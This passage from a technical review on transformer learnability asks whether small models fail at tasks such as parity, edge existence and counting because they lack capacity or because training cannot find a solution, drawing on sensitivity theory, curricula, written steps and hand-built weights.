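| Majority | 2.2 | 12.8 | yes |
| Parity of all bits | 8 | 256 | no |

*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* links this number to how easily a small error in the weights ruins a solution. Let $T_\theta(x)$ be the output of a transformer with weights $\theta$ on the string $x$, with 1 for one answer and −1 for the other. Now shift the weights by a small step $\Delta$ in a random direction. If the model is wide enough for its depth and the inputs are long enough, then on average

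$$\left(T_{\theta+\Delta}(x)-T_\theta(x)\right)^2\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

apart from a term that shrinks exponentially as the model gets wider. For parity, the right side is 1. The output changes as much as if the shifted model answered 0, halfway between the two labels, for every string. For majority, the right side approaches zero as inputs get longer, so the theorem allows solutions that survive small errors.

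Only a very small region of the possible weights therefore computes parity, and a training step that ends just outside it barely reduces the loss. But the theorem describes what happens as inputs grow longer and gives no figure for eight bits, so it is a plausible explanation for the failure at that length but doesn't prove the cause.

Sensitivity has clear gaps as a general measure of difficulty. The theory applies to functions of bits, so it covers only nine of the 19 tasks. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) describes a broader version that counts separate groups of tokens where changing any one group would change the answer. Among the nine tasks, only parity is hard because of its sensitivity. The trained models also failed at binary addition and at tasks that combine several retrieved bits, all of which have low sensitivity.

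Binary addition has a low value because of the version of the task that the theory can handle, in which the model checks a proposed sum. A random proposal is almost always wrong and usually stays wrong after one bit flips. In the experiment, the models had to produce the sum themselves, and flipping one input bit always changes that answer.

Average sensitivity also depends on the choice of inputs. The table assumes that all strings are equally likely, but in the experiment half of the strings for "are all bits ones?" were all ones, so that both answers were equally common. Flipping any bit of an all-ones string changes the answer, so average sensitivity on the experiment's data was more than half the input length, or over 128 at 256 bits. The models still learned the task. High sensitivity on the training data doesn't make a task hard if a simple rule, such as looking for a zero, solves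 it.

### Whether anything but size brings the ability out

Edge existence seems to need a large model. In this task, the model reads a list of edges in a directed graph, such as A → B and C → A, followed by a pair of nodes, and has to report whether the list contains that exact edge. At least one of the large language models that Altabaa and colleagues tested solved it with 128 edges, but their small transformers failed to learn it.

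The small transformers succeeded when Altabaa and colleagues trained them with a label on every edge, showing whether it matched the query, instead of a label on only the final answer. The same four-layer model then solved the task at every size from 8 to 256 edges except 128, where its best run reached 87%, just under the threshold.

The new version also moved the query to the front of the input. A left-to-right model can then use the query as it processes each edge, which was impossible when the query came last. Part of the improvement may come from this easier order. To separate the effects of the two changes, researchers could put the query first but label only the final answer.

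The original order doesn't need a larger model either, because two layers are enough. In the first layer, attention copies the first node of each edge into the position of the second, and both nodes of the query into the final position. In the second layer, a head at the final position attends to the edge that matches both nodes. If a fixed marker in the input scores higher than a half match but lower than a full match, the head attends to the marker whenever the edge is missing. The four-layer model therefore had enough capacity for the task in its original order, but training failed to find a solution.

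#### Written steps and easier examples

Performance on parity also depends on training. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, one head and a width of 64 on the parity of ten hidden positions. Over 20 phases, the task became harder and the model could write more intermediate tokens. Accuracy stayed close to perfect in all phases. With the same sequence of examples but no intermediate tokens, performance got steadily worse, so starting with easier examples was not enough on its own.

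Success with written steps doesn't show what a model could do in a single pass. GPT-5, for example, failed at parity with reasoning off. Altabaa and colleagues found that with reasoning on, it solved most of the tasks, including parity, at lengths up to 128. Its weights were the same in both cases, so spreading the work over several passes was enough without making the model larger.

Removing the written steps during training gives more direct evidence. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained a simplified transformer on the parity of 9 out of 20 bits and removed one written step at a time. By the end, its attention had settled on the relevant positions. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) fine-tuned models on parity either directly or in stages that lengthened the problem or withdrew hints. Training in stages led to a solution after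 about 200 samples, while direct training took about a million.

### Tests that separate the explanations

In these tests, a single success at the same size settles the question of capacity, but another failure doesn't.

Setting the weights by hand is the strongest test of capacity because it doesn't depend on training. The hand-built model must have the same width, depth, precision and input format as the model that failed, and a solution for one input length shows capacity only at that length.

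Training with more seeds is simple but can take a lot of compute. If a model fails in 25 independent runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 11% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Longer training is also simple, but it doesn't always work. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) trained transformers on a noisy form of sparse parity. With a fixed number of steps, they couldn't fit even the training examples if the training set was large. On 22-bit strings, the models fitted the largest set less well than a set of 24,000 examples, despite ten times as many steps. They did better when they spent the first 90% of training on a tenth of the data and then switched to all of it.

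Denser supervision, a bonus on attention scores and pretraining on easier tasks all guide the model towards a solution. To show that the original model had enough capacity, researchers should remove this help before the final test, or show that the model's own weights could have had the same effect. The addition curriculum meets the first, stricter standard, because its last stage was ordinary training on addition. The bonus on attention scores meets only the second, because it stayed in place throughout training but a single head can produce the same attention pattern from its own weights.

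The table applies these tests to seven failures.

| Task and model that failed | Can a model of this size represent it? | What helped, or what remains to be tried | Does the failure show a lack of capacity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction, one layer | Not on very long inputs: at width 64 with one head, the proof applies beyond about 6,000 tokens | A second layer helps; hand-built one-layer weights for short inputs remain to be tried | Yes for very long inputs, open for short ones |
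| Minimum and maximum together, one head | Yes for short lists of digits, if the head is wide enough to pass on the whole list | A second head makes the task much cheaper when the range of numbers is very large | Only for narrow heads with a linear read-out and a very large range |
| Counting, width much smaller than the vocabulary | Yes in principle, with large attention scores and a feed-forward part that grows with input length | More width, layers and heads all help; training from hand-built weights remains to be tried | Open |
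| Modular addition, below its usual transition size | Yes | Earlier training on maximum and median raised accuracy from about 15% to over 95% | No |
| Sparse linear map, 16 bits with eight per output | Yes, with one head | Attention bias led to a solution in under 1,000 steps, after almost no progress in 10,000 without it | No |
| Parity of eight bits, four layers | Yes, with one head and eight feed-forward units | Longer training and gradual removal of written steps remain to be tried on this model | No |
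| Edge existence, four layers | Yes, with two layers | Labels on every edge, together with an earlier query | No |

None of the seven failures shows a lack of capacity under all conditions. The proofs in the first two rows establish a limit, but only for inputs much larger than those in most experiments. The clearest case of a lack of capacity is an arbitrary table too large for the model to store.

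Counting is the hardest case to judge because the known solution for narrow models is fragile. One test would be to set a narrow model's weights by hand, check that it counts correctly, shift the weights slightly at random and resume training. If the model returned to the correct solution, narrow models would have the capacity to count, and the difficulty would be reaching that solution from ordinary starting weights. If the model drifted away even after tiny shifts, the solution would exist but be too fragile for training to maintain, and a wider model would help by making a less fragile solution possible.
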